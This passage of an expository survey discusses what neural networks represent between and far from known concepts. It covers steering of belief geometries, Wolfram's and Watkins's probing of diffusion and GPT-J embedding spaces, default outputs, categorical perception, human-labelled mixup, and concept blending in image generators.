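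Adding a suitable penalty to the regression gave a different plane, and steering in it mostly worked. The squared error in the predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.00195, close to the 0.00188 from a method that searches directly for effective directions. The triangle looked more distorted in this plane than in the one from ordinary regression, so the neatest picture of the beliefs was a poor guide to the part of the activation that affects the output.

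Some of the target beliefs can't arise from any input. After the process produces A, the first state always has a probability of at least 37 per cent, and the same holds for the other tokens and their states. So once the network has read a token, no sequence can bring it to the small region around the centre where all three probabilities are below 37 per cent. A point there fails the test of occupancy but still has a correct prediction. Only about 2 per cent of the 496 targets were in this region, so the low average error is weak evidence of how well the network handles it.

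Emneby and colleagues steered the small network at its last stage, as Sarfati and colleagues did with Llama, so both experiments reveal little about how later computation uses the steered activations. In a second experiment, Emneby and colleagues took the activations for two people at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, swapped the parts that track birth year, and let the remaining layers predict the decade of birth. The prediction's typical distance from the other person's decade fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7. Later layers do use this continuous quantity, but one direction gives only partial control over it.

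### Several beliefs and ordinary text

Real text depends on many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into single tokens. Representing beliefs about all five in one joint simplex would take 242 dimensions, but representing them separately takes only 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's activations, and the five beliefs lay in almost perpendicular planes. A midpoint in one plane can therefore represent uncertainty about one process without changing the beliefs about the others.

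*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered it in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the program switched to a neighbouring one. A small model trained on these documents learned to track the hidden direction. Regression on its activations identified the correct direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing. The regression also accounted for about half the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs.

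The model's average activations for the eight directions also contained a ring in the correct order, although it was not the most prominent pattern. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. A model trained on text where the program jumped between directions in any order had no ring. Jerpelea distinguishes this ring of states from the simplex of beliefs about them. The distinction matters for midpoints because the program never steered halfway between two neighbouring directions. A network can learn a ring from the order in which separate states follow each other, even if the process has no states between them.

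The evidence from large models trained on natural text is still preliminary. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might form simplexes. In just a few of them, a point's position in the shape helped with prediction more than any single feature did.

Equal steps may not change a belief by equal amounts either. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models each equal steering step as shifting the logarithm of the odds between two concepts by the same amount, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve, as it did in the earlier example of Monday's and Tuesday's scores.

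### When the middle has a meaning

Interpolation recovers a meaningful in-between state in these cases because the quantity is continuous and examples cover most of its range. The mean of a list of numbers can be 500, and a sequence of tokens can leave two hidden states almost equally likely. The car in the valley meets the same conditions. In Goodfire's interactive version of that experiment, each frame shown blends the 20 nearest recorded frames, so a blurry frame indicates that no real position of the car is nearby.

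The right path still depends on the quantity being interpolated. A straight line suits beliefs about hidden states, where the midpoint should be an even split, but in Llama it changed the spread of a bell curve as well as the mean. The predicted mean passed through 500 on both paths, so an experimenter who tracked only the mean might have concluded that either path led to the right midpoint.

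## Regions far from any named concept

The paths described so far run between two known points, such as two fruits or two days. Most of the space around such a path is far from any named concept, and in 2023 two people explored it and published their findings online. Both explorations were informal, and collected striking outputs with few of the controls that later experiments on language models used.

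### The space around a cat in a party hat

In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), Stephen Wolfram explored a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture step by step. A vector representing a description, such as "a cat in a party hat", guides each step. In his set-up, the space of these vectors had 2,304 dimensions.

He first generated pictures along the straight line from "dog" to "cat". When he continued the line past "cat", the pictures soon became strange. On the line from a plane to a cat, he noticed shapes that could have been wings, a hat or ears.

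Wolfram then generated pictures across a flat slice of the space with the party-hat cat at its centre. Near the centre the cats were recognisable, though some looked demonic. Farther out the cats disappeared while a few hats remained, and beyond those the pictures showed only abstract patterns. Other slices through the same point had a similar layout. He calls the recognisable region "cat island" and the space between such islands "interconcept space".

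Points chosen at random from the whole space most often produced fairly uniform textures made of simple repeated elements. Among the pictures that resembled real things, people were by far the most common, often in pairs or groups and with faces that looked wrong. Some pictures showed torsos without heads, which Wolfram attributes to fashion photographs in the training data.

He suggests that human language has named only a few small regions and left the rest unexplored. He compares the textures found there to nested patterns, which mosaic makers were already using in the early 1200s but nobody studied systematically until the idea of fractals arrived in the late twentieth century. The textures might likewise be things people have not yet named.

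Some features of the pictures can be explained without unnamed concepts. Wolfram thinks their grainy look comes from the network's convolutional layers, which process small patches of a picture. In another experiment, he kept the cat prompt but set all the weights to zero in one of the network's 391 modules at a time. Many of the damaged networks still produced a cat, but some produced structured pictures unrelated to cats. A network can therefore produce a strange, orderly picture even when its prompt names a familiar concept.

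A better test would be to generate several pictures at the same distant point, each from different starting noise. If the point stood for some unnamed thing, all the pictures should show it.

### How small is an island?

Wolfram estimates that each island fills perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. This makes human concepts sound vanishingly rare, but tiny fractions like this follow mostly from the number of dimensions. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power n, so a ball of radius r inside a ball of radius R fills a share of

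(r / R)ⁿ

A disc with 90 per cent of the radius of a larger disc covers 81 per cent of its area, and an ordinary ball with 90 per cent of the radius of a larger ball fills 73 per cent of its volume. In 2,304 dimensions, the smaller ball fills only about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ of the larger ball's volume. To fill half of it, the smaller ball would need 99.97 per cent of the larger ball's radius.

The formula can also convert a share into a radius. A share of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to a radius of 2^(−2000/2304), or about 55 per cent of the full radius. An island of that size at the centre of the space would cover 30 per cent of a flat slice through the centre, and most people looking at the slice would call the island large.

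Even a trillion separate islands of this size would fill only about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸ of the space, so it would be almost entirely empty whatever vocabulary a species had. The share of real photographs or captions whose vectors fall outside every island would be more informative than volume, because it would measure how often people meet something they have no word for.

### Asking for the definition of an unknown vector

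In *Mapping the semantic void* (December 2023), Matthew Watkins explored GPT-J by having it define vectors that matched no token. GPT-J is an open model with 50,257 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Watkins put each vector into the gap in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had the model continue with the most probable token at each step.

Watkins measured distances from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings. Nearly all tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from it. He tried 100 random directions at each of 112 distances, from 0.02 to 22,026.

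| Distance from the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | A member of a group or organisation |
| About 1, where the tokens lie | Members of groups, people with authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or sharp things; holes; pieces of cloth, wood or metal; royalty and religious groups |
| Above 500 | Members of a group with something in common |

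The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well beyond the tokens, and seldom mentioned modern technology. Watkins thought they suggested a "crude, and rather bizarre, ontology", meaning a basic scheme of what exists. He had no explanation and invited readers to offer one.

Watkins found that the tokens lie in two thin shells, one of radius 2 around zero and one of radius 1 around the centroid, and he pictured their overlap as a ring. A commenter, leogao, showed by simulation that a single Gaussian cloud centred away from zero produces the same two shells, because in many dimensions the points of such a cloud form a thin shell around any reference point.

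Measurements of GPT-J fit this account. The centroid is 1.72 from zero. If the tokens lie 1 from the centroid in random directions, which are almost perpendicular to each other and to the centroid's direction, they should be √(1.72² + 1²), or 1.99, from zero and √2, or 1.41, from each other. Watkins measured about 2 and 1.42. The shells are therefore no evidence of how GPT-J organises meaning, although this account does not explain why the centroid is so far from zero.

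### From broccoli to group membership

In a follow-up, *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved along the straight line from the centroid through the embedding of "broccoli". GPT-J defined the points as a vegetable at every distance he tried from about 0.53 to 145. Just past 145, a step of less than 0.05 changed the definition to a member of a group with shared attitudes and beliefs. At a distance of 100, random directions gave holes and small round objects, while this direction still gave a vegetable, so direction matters more than distance over most of the range.

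The sudden switch resembles the borders between stable regions. Janiak and colleagues mapped such regions across two-dimensional slices of a language model's activations, much as Wolfram mapped the area around the concept of a cat.

Watkins also followed the lines between ten words. The definition usually switched from one word to the other about halfway, and when he looked more closely he found that the change was abrupt, with little blending. A few lines did produce blends. Between "purple" and "trumpet", GPT-J described a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple, and between "Laos" and "trumpet" it described a wind instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. On other lines, the definition in the middle matched neither word. Between "London" and "transistor", for example, GPT-J described a person in a position of authority.

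Such definitions may appear because both words are too weak at the midpoint, which contains half of each word's vector, measured from the centroid. On the line through "broccoli", half of the vector was already too little to produce a vegetable, and several other words lost their definitions at similar distances. If so, GPT-J defines a point between "London" and "transistor" as a person in authority because that is what it produces when no word is strong enough, not because that meaning lies between a city and an electronic component.

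### What layer normalisation explains

Several readers objected that Watkins had overlooked layer normalisation, a step that gives each vector a standard size before a layer uses it:

LN(x) = g × (x − average of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b

The average and standard deviation are those of the vector's own 4,096 numbers, and the model learns the lists of numbers g and b. Multiplying x by ten doesn't change the result, so a layer receives a vector's direction from the origin but not its length.

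This changes what Watkins's distances mean. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the centroid, so a point at distance d makes an angle with the centroid of roughly

arctan(d / 1.72)

The angle is 3 degrees at a distance of 0.1, 30 degrees at 1, 80 degrees at 10 and 89 degrees at 100. Close to the centroid, all vectors are practically the same to the first layer, so they get the same definition. Distances from 10 to 22,026 span only the last ten degrees, which explains why "broccoli" keeps its definition over such a wide range.

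Although each layer normalises its input, "broccoli" eventually fails, probably because each layer adds its output to the original vector rather than to the normalised copy. A layer that adds a vector of length 10 can turn a vector of length 2 in almost any direction, but it can turn a vector of length 1,000 by only about half a degree. Very long vectors therefore pass through the model with little change, so the layers can't build up a normal representation of the word.

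Unusual length also cannot explain the results at a distance of 1. Random points there are as long as real tokens and just as far from the centroid, so only their direction is unusual, yet they mostly produced the same few definitions.

### An almost empty input

A random direction has very little in common with any word. If the tokens' own directions from the centroid are roughly random, the best match among 50,257 tokens should have a cosine similarity of only about

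√(2 ln 50,257) / √4,096 ≈ 0.07

At a distance of 1, a random point contains about 7 per cent of its best-matching token's vector, whereas GPT-J described a vegetable only when the mixture contained more than 50 per cent of "broccoli". The model still has to complete the definition, even though the point in effect represents nothing in particular.

A simpler prompt supports this explanation. A colleague of Watkins asked the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained as an assistant, for a typical definition of an empty string (""). The most probable answer was a person who is not a member of the clergy, a definition GPT-J had often given for random vectors. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins compares the model to someone guessing at a word they can't see or hear.

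He also concludes from the empty string that layer normalisation has no central role, because the prompt contains only ordinary tokens. The empty string does show that the themes can appear without strange vectors. But normalisation could still determine which strange vectors have the same effect as an empty string, as it seems to do close to the centroid.

Some of GPT-J's real tokens also behave like random vectors. Watkins had earlier helped discover "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which are so rare in the training data that their embeddings probably moved very little from their random starting values. GPT-3, which has the same tokens, defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person outside the dominant culture and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament. A model that has learned almost nothing about a token seems to reuse the same few definitions.

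### The same themes in sixteen models

The 2024 study repeated the experiment on fifteen more models, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. All of them produced definitions about group membership, and many produced definitions about holes, small round things, and pieces of wood or metal. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, defined some vectors as a person who does not belong to the Mormon church. Watkins regards this similarity as unexpected and only speculates about its cause.

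Much of this could be because all of these models learned to predict similar text from the web. A comment on the post adds that the method favours long, predictable phrases. Each word can be likely after the words before it, even if the complete phrase is rare. If "a person" starts 6 per cent of the possible definitions and no other opening is as common, a model that always picks the most probable token will start every definition with "a person".

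The exact wording of the prompt also matters. At a distance of 0.1, replacing "A typical definition of" with "According to the dictionary" changed about 90 per cent of GPT-J's answers to "to be" or "to become". When Watkins gave base GPT-4 an empty string and started its answer with "a person who is not a member of the Church", over 30 per cent of the continuations named the Mormon church and nearly all the rest named the Church of England. When the double quotation marks were changed to single ones, none of the continuations named the Mormon church. This sensitivity to punctuation suggests that the Mormon answers don't reflect a deep feature of how the model organises concepts.

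These explanations don't account for all the results. When base GPT-4 chose words with some randomness, it also defined the empty string as small round objects and as making holes, so always choosing the most probable word can't be the whole reason for those themes. The peak in variety at distances of 5 to 10 is also unexplained. One commenter, Jan_Kulveit, guessed that such vectors resemble the model's representations of things whose names take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander", but Watkins did not test this.

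### Default answers in other networks

Other kinds of network also fall back on a default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on inputs that were less and less like the training data. The outputs drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input:

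f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ are the correct answers for the N training examples and L is the training loss. For a classifier of ten equally common digits, f* gives each digit a probability of 10 per cent.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to signals shrinking inside the network. A trained layer responds mainly to a few directions that are common in its training data. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal gets weaker from layer to layer until the biases, which are constants each layer adds regardless of the input, dominate the output. These constants alone gave an answer close to f*. The pattern was similar in networks with and without layer normalisation, so normalisation is not necessary for a default answer.

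For a model asked to define a noun, the equivalent of f* could be "a person who is a member of a group". The comparison is loose because Kang and colleagues studied networks that predict a label or number, not ones that write text. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that networks with unlimited numerical outputs and no normalisation can instead give ever more extreme answers. It considers the constant answer more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible value than an absurd one.

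*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct counterpart to Wolfram's pictures. The researchers tested the image generator Midjourney with 130 prompts it was unlikely to have learned, such as invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts produced ten recurring pictures, which the researchers call default images. One shows a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat. Human figures, birds, clouds and plants were common, sometimes merged into strange creatures.

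Simonen and colleagues then searched 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had made from users' short prompts. They grouped similar pictures and kept only the groups whose prompts were unrelated in wording and meaning. This left 4,715 groups, which contained just under 5 per cent of the pictures. These groups are unconfirmed candidates for default pictures, and their share of the total depends on the chosen thresholds. The ten pictures from the first experiment did not appear in this collection, probably because that experiment had used the same starting noise every time. With different noise, the default pictures changed but kept some of their motifs.

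A default image can easily be mistaken for a meaningful response to a prompt. Simonen and colleagues identify the picture generated from "modernika" as a default, although its figure could plausibly be a character named Modernika. The half-human forms in Wolfram's interconcept space could have a similar origin. They resemble the people who appear in so many of the training pictures, and his experiment does not link any particular form to a particular region.

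### Vectors that match no word but have a meaning

A vector far from any word can still have a reliable effect on a model, rather than producing a default. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, and adjusted only that word's embedding. They trained it on questions that ended by asking for "a [new word] answer", followed by answers of a certain kind, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence ones. Across seven kinds of answer, the new words moved the model's behaviour on average 92 per cent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. Some of these embeddings were off-distribution because they were unusually long.

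Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what each new word meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The longer descriptions produced 83 per cent of the full change on average. Watkins's definitions have not been tested in use like this. If GPT-J defines a vector as "to make a hole in something", the vector should also make it write about drills and spades in response to other prompts. Without that check, the definition may only be a result of asking the model for one.

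A vector can even hold a long text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training a single input vector until a language model could reproduce a passage of up to 1,568 tokens from it. The method also works for random sequences of words, so a vector can reliably produce a particular output without standing for any concept. Random sampling would almost certainly never find such a vector, and would be very unlikely to land on "broccoli" either. It therefore reveals little about the most meaningful points in the space.

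Earlier work had also found both kinds of region in one model. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) reports that some parts of the vector space of BERT, an older language model, match distinct senses of words, while others are "voids" with no intelligible sense. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) is more generous towards the gaps. It defines an "expressibility gap" as the set of internal states h with a small margin:

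m(h) = score of the most likely token − score of the second most likely token < ε

where ε is a small threshold. On this account, the states in the gap have meanings that the vocabulary can't express with confidence. But the margin is also small when a model is undecided between two ordinary words or has no information about which word to choose, so a small margin alone is not evidence of an unnamed meaning.

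Default behaviour is the better-supported explanation for the outputs that Wolfram and Watkins collected. It explains why random vectors, glitch tokens and an empty string all produce the same definitions, and Midjourney shows a similar pattern with unknown words. Unexplored concepts may still exist in these spaces, but evidence for them would have to come from vectors with specific, repeatable effects, like those Hewitt and colleagues found by training.

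## What people see in examples between two categories

The test of recognition requires human viewers, but in many of the experiments described so far, only the researchers looked at the output. Psychologists have studied in-between examples since the 1950s, and several groups have recently shown people images that neural networks helped to make. A viewer may see one of the two categories, a hybrid of both, or nothing they can name. Many experiments can't separate these responses because they let the viewer choose only between the two categories. Suppose 100 people look at a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, and 50 choose each category. Half may have seen a cat and half a dog, or all 100 may have seen a hybrid or an unrecognisable smudge and chosen at random.

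### A sharp border between cats and dogs

People often perceive a gradual change as a sudden one. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, trace research on this effect to a 1957 experiment with artificial speech sounds that went from "ba" to "da" in equal physical steps. American English speakers were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba" that differed by the same amount. In this effect, called categorical perception, a difference across the border between two categories is easier to notice than an equal difference within one. Later experiments found it in musical intervals, colours and faces, including a series of pictures that turned Kennedy into Clinton.

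*Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001) and, at greater length, *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2002) describe a well-known study with monkeys. The researchers took pictures of three cats and three dogs, found matching points on the animals' bodies and mixed the shapes in varying proportions. Matching the points made each mixture look like a single animal, whereas averaging the pixels would have laid one animal over another. A mixture counted as a cat if more than half of it came from cats.

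On each trial, a monkey saw a picture of an animal for 0.6 seconds, waited a second and then saw another. If the two animals belonged to the same category, the monkey had to release a lever to earn juice. Two monkeys learned to do this well, correctly classifying animals that were 60 per cent cat about 90 per cent of the time and animals that were 53 per cent cat about 65 per cent of the time. If they had answered "cat" in proportion to the amount of cat, the figures would have been 60 and 53 per cent. An S-shaped curve through these results has a steepest slope of about 5, where a steady change would score 1. Language models averaged 6.2 on the same scale when Marro and colleagues interpolated between pairs of objects.

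Freedman and colleagues also recorded from 395 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps control voluntary behaviour. About a quarter responded differently to cats and dogs. Among neurons whose activity varied with the picture, average activity differed clearly between animals that were 60 per cent cat and those that were 60 per cent dog, but not detectably between 60 per cent cats and pure cats.

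The sharp border came from training, because neighbouring pictures were equally similar all along the path and the monkeys had never encountered cats or dogs before. The researchers later taught one monkey to sort the same pictures into three new groups, each centred on one original cat and one original dog. Neurons recorded afterwards in the same area reflected the new groups but not the old border between cats and dogs.

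The monkeys could not report a hybrid, so the experiment shows how they classified the mixtures but not how the mixtures looked to them. Later work has the same limitation. In *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, monkeys judged similar pictures, and the researchers gave rewards at random for an exact 50:50 mixture, but a monkey still had to treat the pictured animal as one category or the other.

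### The same effect in artificial networks

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that categorical perception follows from learning to classify well. Let x be a position on the path between two categories. In their theory, good classification requires a low value of

Cost = ½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how common inputs at x are, F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change at x, and F_code measures how strongly the network's activity responds to a small change in x. Both F_cat and F_code are forms of Fisher information, which defines the metric that Lobashev and colleagues estimated in Stable Diffusion.

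If the probability q of the first category follows a logistic curve with steepness k, then F_cat equals k²q(1 − q). This is 0.25k² at the border, where q is 0.5, and 0.0099k², about 25 times smaller, where q is 0.99. A network therefore gains most from being sensitive near the border. An ideal observer's ability to tell two neighbouring inputs apart is proportional to the square root of F_code, so this ability should also be highest there.

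Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made a series of images in which a handwritten 4 turns into a 9, and measured the distance between a network's activations for neighbouring images. Before training, the distance was roughly constant along the series. After the network learned to recognise digits, the distance peaked at the border between 4 and 9, and the peak was clearer in the deeper layer.

They did the same with a network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They used a GAN to generate a loop of pictures that went from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog, and back to the first dog. The two stretches within a single species served as a control. In the network's last hidden layer, neighbouring pictures were far apart only where the species changed. In the first layers, the largest difference came where a tongue appeared in the animal's mouth, which does not affect its species.

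This resembles how layers sharpen the borders between stable regions in language models. A language model also learns to choose from a fixed set of answers, its tokens, so the same argument may explain some of that sharpening. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did not test this, since their experiments used only image classifiers and simple artificial data.

### Averages of two photographs

Some classifiers train on in-between examples. Mixup is a widely used training method that averages two pictures and also averages their labels:

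x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the pictures, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is the mixing fraction. With λ = 0.5, a picture of a horse and a picture of a ship become an equal blend of the two, labelled "half horse, half ship". Networks trained this way often recognise new pictures better and are harder to fool.

*Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people agree with such labels, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small, low-resolution photographs in ten categories. For 249 pairs of photographs, 70 participants looked through mixtures in steps of 10 per cent and chose the one they thought other people would see as an even split. On average, they chose a mixture close to 50:50. But for 101 of the pairs, the average choice in at least one version of the task was 15 or more percentage points from the middle. Some of this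 is inconsistency, since people who repeated the task typically moved their choice by one step.

Another 81 people did the reverse. They saw one of 2,070 mixtures, learned which two categories it contained and estimated the proportions. Their typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve, so a mixture with somewhat more of one category tended to look as if it had much more. They were also less confident the more even the mixture was, with average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, falling from 0.79 for 90:10 mixtures to 0.72 for 75:25 and 0.63 for 50:50.

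People's judgements matched the numerical midpoint on average, but they differed greatly between pictures. People judged one equal mixture of a bird and a cat to be 99 per cent bird, and one equal mixture of a car and a bird to be 87 per cent car. Averaging the pixels gives both photographs the same weight, but a strong outline or a plain background can make one much more visible.

These participants already knew which two categories were mixed, so they couldn't report seeing anything else. Collins and colleagues removed this restriction in a small follow-up with eight people and 100 mixtures. The participants did not know which categories each picture mixed, and estimated the probabilities of what others would see. On average, they assigned 38 per cent of the probability to categories that were not in the mixture. The sketch network also produced a third category when it drew a rabbit between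 a crab and a face, but here the other categories existed only in the viewers' judgement.

The 38 per cent figure probably overstates how often people saw a definite third thing. The scoring method gave some probability to every category a participant had not ruled out, so even a viewer who recognised nothing could have added to the total. The photographs were also hard to make out before mixing, and the follow-up included no unmixed photographs for comparison.

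### Training on people's answers

If mixup's labels disagree with what people see, human labels might be better for training. Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 ordinary photographs and the 2,070 mixtures, varying only the mixtures' labels. The table shows how far the networks' predictions were from labels given by many people, how badly the networks did on pictures altered to fool them, and how far their confidence was from their accuracy. Lower is better in every column.

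| Labels for the mixtures | Mismatch with human labels | Loss on altered pictures | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixtures in training | 2.02 | 13.12 | 0.28 |
| Mixing fraction, as in mixup | 1.65 | 10.62 | 0.23 |
| People's estimates | 1.78 | 11.69 | 0.24 |
| People's estimates and confidence | 1.48 | 8.89 | 0.19 |

People's estimates alone did slightly worse than the mixing fraction. The improvement came only when the researchers also used confidence, by spreading part of each label over all ten categories. The amount of spreading was

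s = 50 × 0.0001^ω

where ω is the reported confidence. For the average confidence at the midpoint, 0.63, s is 0.15, compared with 0.035 for the 0.79 that people reported near the ends. A doubtful picture therefore got a much vaguer label.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the human judgements. Collins and colleagues chose 50 and 0.0001 because they worked well on other photographs, but they did not apply the same spreading to mixup's own labels. If vaguer labels near the middle help by themselves, a formula based only on λ might work just as well.

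They also fitted an S-shaped curve to people's estimates for each pair of categories and used it to label an unlimited supply of new mixtures. The results were almost identical to those of ordinary mixup, with a mismatch of 1.16 against 1.15. The loss on altered pictures fell from 7.46 to 7.32, but the margins of error were more than two points. Correcting the proportions to match human perception therefore made no measurable difference, though the fitted curves did not include confidence.

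### Images from a network's own border

Cross-fades are easy to control but look unnatural. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, instead searched for pictures of digits on the boundaries between categories in trained classifiers. They looked either for a picture to which a single classifier gave equal probabilities of, say, 3 and 7, or for one that two classifiers confidently classified differently, one as a 3 and the other as a 7.

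When earlier methods search for pictures on a classifier's border between two digits, they often produce noise that people can't recognise, so people's answers are nearly random. Wei and colleagues avoided this by having a diffusion model generate the pictures while the classifiers steered it towards the border. They also used the judgements of 276 participants to predict which pictures people would probably not accept as digits, and discarded those. A picture on a classifier's border can therefore look like noise or like an ambiguous digit, depending on whether the search stays close to real handwriting.

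Another 246 people then identified 19,943 of the pictures by pressing one of ten buttons. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if at least 80 per cent of the answers were either of the two intended digits, with each of the two getting at least 10 per cent. They called the result a bias if nearly everyone chose the same intended digit. These two outcomes covered close to 80 per cent of the pictures. For the rest, people often chose other digits.

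Most of the pictures did not divide people evenly, and about half drew almost unanimous answers. The share of successes was above 35 per cent for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3 per cent for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The definition of success is also generous, because each picture received about six answers and one person disagreeing with five others was enough, even if that person had pressed the wrong button.

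Most answers went to the two intended digits. If people had seen nothing recognisable and guessed, their answers should have spread over all ten. There was no button for "both", so the answers do not show whether anyone saw a hybrid of a 4 and a 9. People took longer over the pictures that caused more disagreement, which suggests that at least some of them noticed the ambiguity.

The classifiers were poor at predicting which border pictures people would disagree about. For one network, the correlation between its own uncertainty and the disagreement among people was only 0.08, rising to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The first figure is low partly because the researchers had selected many of the pictures for which a classifier was equally unsure, and a quantity that hardly varies can't predict much. Even so, the classifiers' borders clearly differed from people's, and they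 also differed from one another. When two classifiers disagreed about a picture, people agreed with the convolutional networks much more often than with a simple linear classifier.

Disagreement between people could mean that each person has a slightly different border, or that everyone is guessing. Wei and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network on each participant's answers. Each copy predicted that participant's choices about 5 percentage points more accurately than the copy trained on everybody's answers. The differences between people are therefore partly stable, although a habit of favouring certain buttons could produce a similar improvement.

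A second experiment, with 18 people in a laboratory, tested this more directly. For each pair of participants, the researchers generated pictures that the two people should see as different digits, such as a 4 and a 9. The two people chose different digits from the intended pair only about 3 percentage points more often than with the original pictures. But when they did differ, they did so in the predicted direction 12 points more often, which is more than chance would explain.

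The researchers found similar results with generated photographs from nine broad categories, and people disagreed more about these than about digits. They disagreed most about images between birds and monkeys, crabs and insects, and frogs and turtles.

### Blends made on purpose

The digit experiments looked for pictures that could pass for either category. A designer who wants an elephant duck needs a picture in which people see both categories at once, as they do in BigGAN's dogflowers. *Does Stable Diffusion Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Melzi, Peñaloza and Raganato, 2023) compared two ways of making such pictures. One gave Stable Diffusion the midpoint between the vectors for two prompts, such as "frog" and "lizard", and the other used the single prompt "frog lizard". The experiment used eight pairs of words, with ten starting patterns of noise for each.

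The most detailed results are for "duck" and "elephant". At the midpoint, three of the ten pictures clearly combined the two animals. A quarter of the way from either end, most showed just a duck or just an elephant. The typed prompt "elephant duck" also produced several blends, but the elephant usually dominated. The midpoint vector gave a hybrid with some noise patterns and not with others, so the vector alone does not determine whether a hybrid appears.

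Four of the pairs came from splitting a compound word. One path from "butter" to "fly" went through a butterfly, which looks like neither butter nor a housefly. Melzi and colleagues call this surprising and suggest further study. The text encoder has probably learned to associate the two words with "butterfly", so the middle image reflects English spelling more than anything butter and flies share. Typed prompts were even more strongly tied to known phrases, and "spider man" always produced the superhero.

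Melzi and colleagues judged these pictures themselves. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which 100 people evaluated blends of 22 pairs of concepts. Only one of the four methods tested used a point between two prompt vectors. Another switched from the first prompt to the second partway through removing the noise, and a third alternated between the prompts at every step. The fourth gave one prompt to the first half of the network and the other to the second half.

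No method was best for every kind of pair. The results also depended on the order of the prompts, the distance between the concepts and the starting noise. Order doesn't affect an exact midpoint, but it matters when the model switches from one prompt to the other partway through generating an image, because the early steps of a diffusion model largely fix the layout and the later ones add detail. A blend that people like may therefore combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another without coming from any point between the two concepts.

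Comparing pictures also has a limitation as a measure of recognition. *Vibe Spaces for Creatively Connecting and Expressing Visual Concepts* (2025) had ten people compare pairs of source images by their creative potential and by how hard they would be to blend. It turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a viewer prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

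Adding the same number to every score s leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The scores can therefore rank items, but they can't show whether any of them is good, because one item would come first even if all of them were failed blends.

*Visual Conceptual Blending with Large-scale Language and Vision Models* (2021), an earlier study, comes closer to testing whether people see a hybrid, because it asked about the blend separately from the two objects. It showed people two generated pictures at a time and asked in which they recognised the first object more, in which they recognised the second more, and which blended the two better. A picture of an elephant standing beside a duck could do well on the first two questions and badly on the third. Nine people answered each question for every comparison, and they preferred pictures from two systems built on CLIP to those from an older GAN.

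The questions named both objects, though, and people find a duck's bill in a picture much more easily after hearing the word "duck". A stricter test would show each picture without naming either object, let viewers describe it in their own words, and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

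## Whether a region between concepts can be a concept that people lack

Viewers of a picture that blends an elephant and a duck can name both animals. Some points between familiar concepts might instead belong to a concept that people don't have. To recognise such a concept, we would first need to know what distinguishes a concept from an arbitrary region of space. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposes that a concept is a region with a particular shape.

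### Concepts as convex regions

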